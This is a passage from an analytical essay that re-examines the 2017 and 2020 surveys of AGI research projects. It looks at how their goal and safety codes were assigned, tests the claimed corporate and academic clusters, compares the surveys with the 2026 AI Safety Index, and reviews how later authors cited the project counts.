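| Ecocentric | To benefit natural ecosystems | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Animal welfare | To benefit nonhuman animals | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Unspecified | | 10 | 17 | 18 |

The columns add up to more than the number of projects because some projects stated several goals. In the 2020 set, 19 projects did, and two of those (SingularityNET and the Irish project Fairy Tale) stated four each.

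Intellectualist goals were the most common in the original 2017 set, and humanitarian goals were the most common in 2020. Most of this change came from the wider search, which found many small companies. Among the 39 projects new to the 2020 list, 21 stated humanitarian goals and nine stated intellectualist ones. Among the 33 that Baum had already found, 17 stated humanitarian goals and 17 stated intellectualist ones. Company projects tended to state humanitarian goals (26 of the 45 based at least partly in a company), and university projects tended to state intellectualist ones (12 of 15).

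The humanitarian category is very broad. It includes DeepMind partly because the company named climate change among the problems it hoped to help solve. The researchers chose "humanitarian" because DeepMind had written of "helping humanity tackle some of its greatest challenges", but they accept that it may also have wanted to protect ecosystems. The category also includes Prome, a small American company, because one of its blog posts contained the words "we want to push humanity forward".

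Small differences in wording could change a code. AIBrain, which wanted to "augment human intelligence with AI", was coded as intellectualist, while Cyc, whose website said that with AI "we can stretch our human intelligence to do amazing things", was coded as humanitarian. A second reader could easily have given both the same code, or swapped them.

### Why only three companies wanted profit

Only three of the 45 corporate projects state profit as a goal: AGi3, Curious AI in Finland and Xephor Solutions in Austria. The researchers counted a goal only if the project or its team stated it explicitly, so being a company was not enough. The other 42 may also have been interested in making money, and the researchers do not claim otherwise.

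This rule keeps the coders from guessing at motives. It also means the figure of three reflects how companies describe themselves more than what they want. Several others nearly qualified for the profit code, including Graphen, which called its work "products", and New Sapience, which planned to license its AGI to others.

The researchers also classified goals inconsistently. Their evidence for Curious AI's goal is a promise that customers would see "immediate savings over existing IT systems and processes", and their evidence for Xephor's is that it wanted to help its customers become leaders in their fields. Both statements are about the customers' money. Cognitive Science & Solutions, a small American company, wrote about making money itself, saying there was "no shortage of opportunities" to "monetize our technology", but the researchers listed its goals as unspecified.

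The researchers name three corporate projects that rejected profit as a goal: GoodAI, Vicarious and WILLIAM, although WILLIAM's own entry lists it as a nonprofit. GoodAI, a Czech company owned by the computer game entrepreneur Marek Rosa, said its work was not about making money. A company can also sell products to pay for some other aim, as SingularityNET said it would. So the number of projects with profit as a final goal is above three and probably below 45, and the survey data don't allow a narrower range.

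The researchers generally disregarded statements by related organisations, such as a parent company, but they made exceptions. For example, they took AERA's two goals, humanitarian and intellectualist, from the ethics policy of its partner institute, which the project leader's website linked to.

### Whether shared goals would calm a race

Fitzgerald and colleagues found a "modest consensus" for humanitarian goals, especially among the larger projects. They suggested that this consensus could make projects less eager to compete, which would mean lower enmity in the racing model.

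Similar stated goals may not prevent enmity between projects, for two reasons. The first, which the researchers raise themselves, is that projects can describe different goals in the same words. One might want AGI to make everyone richer and another might want it to make everyone freer. The second is that enmity also depends on trust. A team can share a rival's goal of benefiting humanity and still have a strong reason to build AGI first, because it expects the rival to build something dangerous or keep the benefits.

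Such statements are also easy to make. The researchers warn that some projects may pursue their own interests while publicly presenting themselves as responsible, and they suggest interviewing developers to learn more. The published statements do show that hardly anyone was openly pursuing AGI for personal benefit, a goal the researchers knew from earlier writing but did not find in their data.

### Four codes for safety

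For safety, each project got exactly one code:

- **Active on safety:** the project makes dedicated efforts to address AGI safety issues.
- **Moderate on safety:** it acknowledges the issues but has no dedicated efforts.
- **Dismissive on safety:** it argues that the concerns are incorrect or misguided.
- **Unspecified:** the sources did not allow a judgement.

Some projects took safety seriously but also mocked other people's safety concerns. These projects received the more favourable code. A project with dedicated safety efforts was coded as active on safety whatever else its leader said, and one that acknowledged some dangers while dismissing others was coded as moderate.

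| Engagement on safety | Original 2017 set | Revised 2017 set | 2020 set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Moderate | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Dismissive | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Unspecified | 26 | 39 | 38 |
| All projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |

Fitzgerald and colleagues report that a larger share of projects were active or moderate on safety in 2020 than in the 2017 survey. The share rose from 38 to 42 per cent, but all of the rise was in the moderate group. The active share fell from 29 to 25 per cent, because few of the newly found projects were active on safety. The fairer comparison over time is between the revised 2017 set and the 2020 set, and there the number of projects active on safety rose by two.

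### How little it took to be active on safety

OpenAI and DeepMind are both active on safety, and the main evidence is their joint research on training software from human judgements. People watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better clip in each pair. The agent learned from these choices what people wanted, so nobody had to write the goal down exactly. This research is directly relevant to the problem of giving an AGI safe goals, which Barrett and Baum had listed among the conditions for a catastrophe.

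Cyc is also active on safety. Its partner company, Lucid AI, said that its software gave logical justifications for and against each conclusion, which human experts could review, and that this led to greater trust. Being able to inspect a machine's reasoning could well make it safer, but business software is often sold on the same feature. The quoted passage doesn't mention AGI or any danger from it.

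The evidence for Cognitive Science & Solutions is even thinner. Its entry quotes a line from the company's website describing its AI as trustworthy, explainable, reliable and repeatable. That line is the basis for giving the company, which has about five people or fewer, the same safety code as OpenAI.

Other projects did more on safety but got a lower code. Charles Simon, who created Brain Simulator II, had written a book, *Will Computers Revolt?*, with a chapter on the threats AGI could pose. The researchers credit his project with a thorough discussion of long-term risks, yet code it as moderate on safety. They also code Mauhn, the Belgian company with capped profits, as moderate, though it advertised a "focus on ethics and safety". They counted another company's slogan as a dedicated effort, and it is hard to see why they did not count Mauhn's.

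The researchers had similar trouble deciding whose statements to count and what kinds of safety to include. They rated Facebook's CommAI project moderate on safety because Facebook helped to found the Partnership on AI, which expresses concern about safety, although they found no safety work in CommAI itself. Microsoft was also a founder, as the researchers mention in the entry for Maluuba, a company Microsoft bought, but they rated Microsoft's own research group unspecified. That group had worked extensively on aircraft safety, which the researchers set aside as unrelated to AGI. But they rated Vicarious active on safety partly because it promised to "maintain high standards of industrial safety" in its robots.

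The 18 projects that are active on safety can be sorted by the evidence their entries give:

| Evidence given for "active on safety" | Projects |
|---|---|
| Published research | AERA, DeepMind, FLOWERS, Leabra, LIDA, NARS, OpenAI |
| A named safety team | GoodAI |
| Statements on websites or in promotional papers | AGI Laboratory, Big Mother, Cognitive Science & Solutions, Cyc, Fairy Tale, New Sapience, OpenCog, Susaro, Vicarious, Whole Brain Architecture Initiative |

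Some of the ten projects in the last row had thought hard about safety. Big Mother said it would take longer than its planned 50 to 100 years if safety required it. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese nonprofit, argued that modelling AGI on the human brain was a "relatively safe choice", and that decision affects the whole design. The entries also omit some safety work. OpenCog's cites only the project's wiki, though its leader, Goertzel, had published papers on making AGI ethical. But going by the entries, only eight of the 72 projects had published safety research or had people assigned to it.

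### The projects that dismissed the danger

Only four projects in 2020 were dismissive on safety, and all four were private companies. They had different reasons.

Cerenaut Research, an Australian company, wrote on its blog that it wasn't concerned about "paperclip maximizers", a reference to a thought experiment in which a powerful AI whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up everything else to make them. It argued that groups warning of such distant risks were drawing attention away from the harm that AI was already doing. The survey's code for Cerenaut refers only to its view of the distant risks. Cerenaut was a formal partner of the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, which is active on safety.

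Jeff Hawkins, who leads Numenta's HTM project, wrote in 2015, "I don't see machine intelligence posing any threat to humanity." Two years later he argued that humanity's survival might depend on building intelligent machines, which would make too much caution the greater risk. Suzanne Gildert of Sanctuary AI, which makes humanlike robots, thought that more intelligence in the world was better. Eray Özkural, who leads the Turkish project Omega, called the idea of AGI risk "comical".

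Three of the four (all but Omega) stated humanitarian goals, so wanting to help people didn't reliably go with worrying about AGI.

The researchers would have counted more projects as dismissive if they had been less generous. Jovan Williams, who founded the American company Monad, held that nobody needed to think about AGI safety if the AGI was properly built. The researchers took this to imply that a properly built AGI must be safe, and they coded Monad as moderate on safety, though "dismissive" seems to fit at least as well. Richard Loosemore of Susaro had called a whole class of AGI disaster scenarios "extremely implausible", but the researchers coded Susaro as active on safety because the company also promised to build in so much safety that its systems could hardly turn unfriendly. The coding rules allow this. Loosemore had a view on how to make AGI safe and thought the problem mostly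 solved, and the survey has no category for that position.

### Testing the two clusters

In 2017, Baum reported one cluster of academic projects that stated intellectualist goals and were not active on safety, and another of corporate projects that stated humanitarian goals and were active on it. He added that academic projects were "especially absent on safety". Fitzgerald and colleagues repeated both claims in 2020 and called academic projects' weakness on safety a continuing trend.

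The supporting figures combine projects that are active on safety with those that are moderate, although the clusters are described as active. Counting only the active projects would give different figures. The first three rows of the table exclude projects with more than one type of host, and the next two exclude projects with more than one goal.

| Group in the 2020 set | Projects | Active on safety | Active or moderate on safety |
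|---|---|---|---|
| Companies only | 42 | 9 (21%) | 19 (45%) |
| Universities only | 13 | 4 (31%) | 5 (38%) |
| Nonprofits only | 4 | 3 (75%) | 3 (75%) |
| Humanitarian goals only | 20 | 7 (35%) | 11 (55%) |
| Intellectualist goals only | 11 | 3 (27%) | 4 (36%) |
| Goals unspecified | 18 | 2 (11%) | 7 (39%) |

On the combined measure, companies lead universities by 45 per cent to 38, a gap that one more qualifying university project would have closed. Counting only projects that were active on safety, universities lead by 31 per cent to 21. That gap is also small, and the university figure would fall to 23 per cent if Leabra were counted as moderate on safety, as it is in the introduction to the survey's project list. The two kinds of host therefore seem to have differed little.

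The companies' lower share comes mostly from the new entries. Of the 16 corporate projects that had been on Baum's list, including those with a second host, six (38 per cent) were active on safety, compared with five of the 13 academic ones (also 38 per cent). Of the 29 companies that the wider search added, only four were active on safety.

University projects look even better if the test requires published safety research or a safety team. Five of the 15 academic projects would pass, compared with three of the 45 corporate ones. This test favours academics, though, because publishing papers is part of their job. Their safety papers were also few, and all the dated ones came out before the survey's 2018–2020 window. The earliest is from 2010, when Stan Franklin of LIDA collaborated with ethicists on moral decisions by AGIs, and the latest is the 2017 paper behind Leabra's code. One or two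 old papers are better evidence that the researchers had thought about the problem than that anyone was still working on it in 2020.

Engagement on safety differed slightly more by goal. Eleven of the 20 purely humanitarian projects were active or moderate on safety, compared with four of the 11 purely intellectualist ones. This difference would also have nearly disappeared if two more of the intellectualist projects had been active or moderate.

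The corporate cluster does exist in a narrower form, however, in that corporate projects with humanitarian goals engaged with safety more often than other corporate projects. Of the 26 with humanitarian goals, nine were active on safety and six were moderate. Of the other 19, one was active (Cognitive Science & Solutions) and four were moderate.

Part of that link may come from the method. A company with a full website gives the coders more information on both questions, and 12 of those 19 companies have unspecified goals. Sometimes the coders could base both codes on one sentence. Fairy Tale described itself as "Helping humanity create safe artificial general intelligence", and GoodAI wanted to develop safe general AI to help humanity. Companies promoting safety and public benefit together may have been sincere, but the two codes are not independent evidence of how a company behaved.

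The academic cluster is harder to find. Twelve of the 15 academic projects stated intellectualist goals, and five of those 12 were active on safety. None of the other three was, so every academic project that was active on safety had stated intellectualist goals, the reverse of what the cluster would suggest. The seven academic projects that do fit the cluster, with intellectualist goals and no activity on safety, are ACT-R, Blue Brain, CLARION, the Human Brain Project, NiHA, Sigma and Soar. Four of them had American military connections, but so did Leabra and LIDA, which were active on safety.

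Fitzgerald and colleagues describe these academics as "disregarding safety in their pursuit of AGI". This is stronger than their coding, which lists all seven as unspecified on safety rather than dismissive. Paul Rosenbloom of Sigma came closest to dismissing the subject. In a 2013 interview he doubted whether superhuman general intelligence was possible, but he also explored what would follow if it was, and said he had no particular expertise in the matter.

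The researchers used the cluster of academic projects to argue for review boards at universities, but the survey gives no good reason to think that academics needed supervision more than companies did.

### Whether safety was widely neglected

Fitzgerald and colleagues call their data "strongly suggestive of widespread neglect of safety among AGI R&D projects". They also warn that they may have overstated the neglect, because a project could work on safety without saying so. This warning matters more if "neglect" means doing no safety work than if it means not discussing safety publicly.

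There is good evidence that most projects said little or nothing about safety. In 2020, 38 of the 72 projects had no identifiable position, and another 12 acknowledged the issue without doing anything specific about it. A company can easily say that it cares about safety, and doing so makes it look responsible, so one that had thought about the subject would usually have had a reason to mention it. Silence on a website therefore probably reflects a lack of interest in many cases.

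The evidence is weaker for the claim that most projects were doing too little for the danger they posed. Half of the 38 projects that were silent on safety were small. A programmer with an unfinished GitHub page is not endangering anyone by not publishing a safety plan. Psychologists who build a computer model of human memory might reasonably not consider it dangerous, even if the survey counts it as AGI.

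Seven of the 19 projects that were medium-sized or larger (37 per cent) were active on safety, compared with 21 per cent of the smaller projects. Nine of the 19 had no identifiable position, including Microsoft's research group, Uber's laboratory and both of the large Swiss brain simulations.

The rough staff estimates used earlier support this. Projects that were active on safety made up a quarter of the list but employed an estimated two-fifths of the people, or slightly fewer. About half of those employees were at OpenAI and DeepMind. A project counted as active if it had any dedicated safety effort, even one researcher in a laboratory of a hundred, so these figures don't show how many people worked on safety.

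Elsewhere, the researchers were fairly strict about not inferring a position that a project hadn't stated. They left AIBrain unspecified even though its chief scientist, Steve Omohundro, had done well-known work on AI safety, because he hadn't done it for AIBrain. They left Baidu unspecified because its former chief scientist, Andrew Ng, had called fears about killer robots "overblown" without referring to AGI. Interviews would therefore probably have led the researchers to reclassify some of the 38 unspecified projects, either as engaged with safety or as dismissive of it.

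"Widespread silence" would have been a safer phrase than "widespread neglect", since a project that said nothing about safety may still have worked on it. There is more doubt about the projects that did discuss safety, because the survey recorded whether they were making an effort without assessing its quality.

### Grading developers instead of sorting them

Reviewers have since tried to answer that question for the largest developers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026) about twice a year, in which it grades companies from A+ to F. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies, according to Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025), and the July 2026 edition covers nine.

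Seven outside reviewers graded the nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They relied mainly on public policies, research and company disclosures, and also used answers to a questionnaire sent to each company. Fitzgerald and colleagues had similarly relied on websites and papers.

Anthropic had the highest average, 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4, while OpenAI had 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. The area closest to the survey's idea of AGI safety is "existential safety", which covers preparation for the most severe outcomes. The best grade in that area was a D+, and six of the nine companies got an F, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. The reviewers credited companies with some real work, including,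 according to Axios, research into what happens inside a model, monitoring of the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and plans for a loss of control. The overall verdict was still that the efforts were "entirely inadequate", according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

In the 2020 survey, OpenAI and DeepMind were both coded as "active" on safety, the highest category. In 2026, neither could have received more than a D+ for existential safety. The lower grades don't necessarily mean the companies got worse. Their systems had become far more capable, so the same effort would count for less, and the 2026 reviewers were judging whether companies were doing enough. Under the 2020 rules, any company with some dedicated safety research would still be coded as active, even one that received an F in 2026.

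The two methods also treat silence differently. Fitzgerald and colleagues coded a silent project as "unspecified", which leaves open whether it was careful. The index has no such code, and its reviewers had to grade every company. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer the questionnaire, and all but Alibaba received an overall F. Their practices may be that poor, or the reviewers may have had less evidence to credit. Grading silence harshly gives companies a reason to publish, which helps anyone trying to hold them to account. But as a measure of what happens inside a company, it has the same weakness as "widespread neglect".

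Mistral, a French company that lets anyone download and modify its models, told the news agency AFP that the Future of Life Institute's index didn't suit its way of developing AI. People who disagree with the institute about the danger of AGI would choose other indicators, so they may not consider its grades fair. The survey's codes mostly avoid this dispute because they don't rank projects' safety work.

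The index is also limited in its coverage. Only three of its nine companies, OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook (now Meta), have a counterpart on the 2020 list. It leaves out university laboratories, nonprofits and companies of five people. To grade 72 projects on 37 indicators, reviewers would have to make 2,664 judgements, most of them about projects that had published almost nothing to judge.

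## How later work has used the surveys

Later authors have mostly used the surveys for the total number of projects, which is the easiest to quote; the breakdown of projects by country or type of host; or details of particular projects, which are the easiest to get wrong.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), which collected research on the dangers of AGI and possible remedies, made early use of the 2017 survey. One sentence in its introduction refers readers to Baum for an inventory of AGI projects and their attitudes to ethics and safety, without quoting any figures. Most of the work reviewed was about technical problems, so Everitt, Lea and Hutter needed another source for readers interested in the developers. Hutter's theory AIXI was one of the 45 projects in the survey.

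### Citing how projects divide

A 2021 sociological study of academic writing on AGI ethics relied more heavily on the 2020 survey. Using 81 articles and books, it compared the writing of technical researchers, such as computer scientists, with that of philosophers and people in neighbouring fields. When explaining why the study covered only academics, though much of the work on AGI happens elsewhere, the author cited the survey to show that many projects belong to private companies and that some have government or military backing. The military links were mostly research grants, so "backing" is a strong word for them. The point about companies is sound, since 45 of the 72 projects were based at least partly in one.

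The author then cited a less reliable finding from the survey, that corporate projects pay more attention to safety than academic ones. The author concluded from this that the safety side of the debate was underdeveloped in academia, and that the academic debate needed attention more urgently. Fitzgerald and colleagues do report such a difference, but a recount of their entries shows only a small gap.

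Even a large gap wouldn't have supported the conclusion, because the survey coded what AGI projects published about themselves, and much academic writing on AGI safety comes from people who aren't building AGI, such as those at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. The author also chose to study academics because most people in the wider debate had academic training, so the study doesn't depend on the survey alone.

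The first survey was used in a similar way in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues. The paper was based on a 2018 meeting about how the great powers might coordinate on AGI, held by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with emerging technologies. For an overview of who would have to cooperate, they repeated Baum's findings that just over half the projects were American, that almost all were in the United States or an allied country, and that few had military connections. They also repeated his inference that these findings suggested a "relatively cooperative" field.

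Baum attended the meeting, and Armstrong and Yampolskiy, whose work the surveys draw on, co-wrote the white paper. The white paper's agreement with the surveys therefore adds little independent support. Part of the evidence was that every project in China or Russia had strong ties to Western organisations or to the international academic community. In the 2020 entries, most of the Chinese projects' links to the United States were company offices. Elsewhere in the white paper, Duettmann and colleagues write that China and the United States already seemed to be competing over military uses of AI. Laboratories could have friendly relations despite this competition, but those relations would be less reassuring if the two armed forces later took an interest in AGI.

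Two other passages in the white paper bear on the survey, although its authors don't make the connection. They call for a full mapping of developers' motives, such as long-term profit, intellectual progress and doing good. Baum had already sorted projects into nearly the same categories, but their summary of his survey omits his findings on goals. They also doubt that anyone could reliably monitor every AGI developer, because AGI research, unlike a nuclear site, may not show up on satellite images. A survey compiled from websites and papers could likewise miss developers who don't want to be found.

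### Reusing the project data

In *Artificial Prometheans*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Mississippi, Menchaca (2020) used Baum's data on individual projects to compare AGI projects in the United States and China. He divided them into for-profit and non-profit groups, counting universities and governments as non-profit, and sorted their goals as humanitarian, intellectualist or other. Where Baum's account of a project seemed wrong to him, he researched the project again.

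Menchaca found that 37 of the 45 projects, or 82 per cent, had some American or Chinese involvement. He reached this total by adding four numbers:

- 23 projects led from the United States;
- 7 projects led from elsewhere with an American partner;
- 6 projects led from China;
- 1 American-led project with a Chinese partner.

The last of these, Goertzel's CogPrime, is already among the 23, so the total can't be more than 36. Menchaca also writes that three of the Chinese projects, Baidu, Tencent and SingularityNET, had American partners. If those three are among the seven in the second group, he counted them twice too, and the correct total is 33, or 73 per cent. With either total, the two countries still account for most of the list.

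His main conclusion, that China's AGI projects were mainly run by the government because the Communist Party wanted direct control of them, has a bigger problem than the double counting. Only two of the seven Chinese projects he counted were government projects, both at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution. Three were companies (Baidu, Tencent and Real AI). The other two were Goertzel's SingularityNET and CogPrime, which the Chinese government did not run. He put these two in the non-profit group along with the Academy's projects.

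The later recoding weakens the conclusion further. Without SingularityNET, which is no longer coded as Chinese, and the American-led CogPrime, three of the remaining five projects are companies. Menchaca couldn't have known this, because he finished his thesis in May 2020, before the revised codes came out. A count of seven projects, two of them wrongly included, can't show that the Chinese government was the most important backer of such research in China, though it may well have been.

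Menchaca made other copying errors. He places Blue Brain, a Swiss project, in China, perhaps by confusing it with the China Brain Project. His list of eight American university projects with military links has MicroPsi where the survey data have LIDA, which could be a slip or a deliberate correction. He also quotes a passage from Baum about racing, but leaves out the names of the researchers who built the model and credits someone else. These errors are small, but they show how carefully anyone reusing the table by hand has to work, since it covers 45 projects with eight codes each.

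*The whole brain architecture approach* (2021), a paper about building AGI by imitating the structure of the brain, cites the survey for its view of a single project, Nengo, which simulates the brain at the level of individual neurons. The survey judged that Nengo was not explicitly aimed at AGI. The paper repeats this judgement accurately, although it depends on what Nengo's developers had said as well as on what they had built.

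### Citing the total

Later work most often cites the number of projects as proof that people are seriously trying to build AGI. In *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, a review of 16 journal articles, McLean, Read and colleagues (2021) note that many experts doubt AGI will ever exist, but that "despite the scepticism" Baum had identified 45 active projects. An anonymous contributor to a forum for hobbyist operating system developers makes the same argument more bluntly in a thread titled *If the artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a dream*. In the rest of the title, the contributor asks why the survey then found 72 projects.

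The number of active projects doesn't show that AGI can be built, just as the number of alchemists didn't show that lead could be turned into gold. It shows that the people running the projects think AGI is possible, or at least worth trying to build, which sceptics already knew. The number does rebut the objection that planning for AGI is premature because nobody is trying to build it. McLean and colleagues' argument that risk controls should come early requires only that people are trying.

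They also used an old figure. The journal received their paper in January 2021 and published it that August. By then the second survey was available, and they could have cited its count of 72 projects or its revised figure of 70 for 2017.

Authors differ in how much of the original qualification they keep:

| Source | Total given | Date | Warning that projects may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The whole brain architecture approach* | At least 72 | End of 2020 | Yes |
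| Duettmann and colleagues | 45 | 2017 | Partly: the survey "attempted" to find every project |
| McLean and colleagues | 45 | 2017, in the citation | No |
| Menchaca | 45, "all the world's" publicly known projects | 2017, in the citation | Only for secret projects |
| The study of AGI ethics | Approximately 72 "underway" | 2020, in the citation | No |

Only the first keeps both the date and the lower bound. It also correctly reports that the total had changed little since 2017 and that 15 projects were new. It describes these as mostly private, which is just about right, since eight of the 15 were companies.

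"Approximately 72" changes the meaning, because it suggests that the true figure could as easily be 65 as 80, whereas Fitzgerald and colleagues present 72 as a minimum. Menchaca's wording is the furthest from the evidence. He allowed for secret projects but thought he had covered all the public ones, and later that year the second survey added 25 projects to the 2017 total.

Reference works have passed the figure on to a wider public. EPFL's *artificial general intelligence*, an entry on the Swiss university's website, states that a 2020 survey identified 72 active projects in 37 countries. The entry dates the survey correctly, but it also discusses GPT-4, which came out in 2023, and gives no newer count, so a hurried reader could easily take 72 as the current number. The wording closely follows a sentence in the survey's own summary, which has no warning attached, so anyone who copies that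 sentence will omit the warning without meaning to.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's web page for the 2020 survey states that the total "should be taken as a lower bound" and that the results may not match the actual state of the field. The Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page, which introduces all its work on the subject, gives 72 projects in 37 countries without these cautions. That page also summarises the survey as three clusters, adding to the corporate and academic clusters a group of small private companies that had varied goals and were not active on safety.

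Leaving "at least" out of the surveys' counts makes the field look smaller than it was, but changing the definition of AGI can make it look larger. The surveys require an AGI to reason across many domains, not to match a person. Everitt and colleagues define it as equalling or exceeding human intelligence in a wide variety of tasks, and McLean and colleagues expect it to exceed human intelligence "in every aspect". Blue Brain's digital mouse would not meet the last standard, and neither would several models of human thinking. McLean and colleagues' readers would probably assume that 45 groups were trying to build something cleverer than people in every way, which Baum did not find. The different definition seems to me a more serious problem than the missing "at least", because it changes what is being counted.

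### Reviews and successors

Most of these authors take the findings as given where they cite the surveys. The exception is Menchaca, who checked some of Baum's codes, but only for his own purposes. The most thorough published check on the 2017 survey is still the Institute's own revision of 46 codes in 2020. It is not clear whether anyone has published a full review of either survey, or whether the Institute has had to answer one.

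The Institute's AI page listed no third edition as of January 2025, more than four years after the second, though the first two had come three years apart. The page does list later papers on subjects the survey covered, including two from 2021. Cihon, Schuett and Baum wrote about the corporate governance of AI, the policy area that Fitzgerald and colleagues had recommended for attention. De Neufville and Baum reviewed work on collective action on AI, which covers the problem behind the racing model.

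PitchBook's *2024 Emerging Space Brief AGI Research* (2024) tracks the number and value of venture capital deals in AGI research from 2018 to 2024. It can show investment in the field, which the surveys can't, but it counts deals rather than projects, so a start-up that raises money three times is counted three times. It leaves out university laboratories and programmers working alone, and so would miss all the purely academic projects on the 2020 list, including both of the large Swiss ones.

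*Artificial Intelligence and Innovation Ecosystem*, a paper from July 2026, cites the 2020 survey nearly six years after Fitzgerald and colleagues finished collecting their data.
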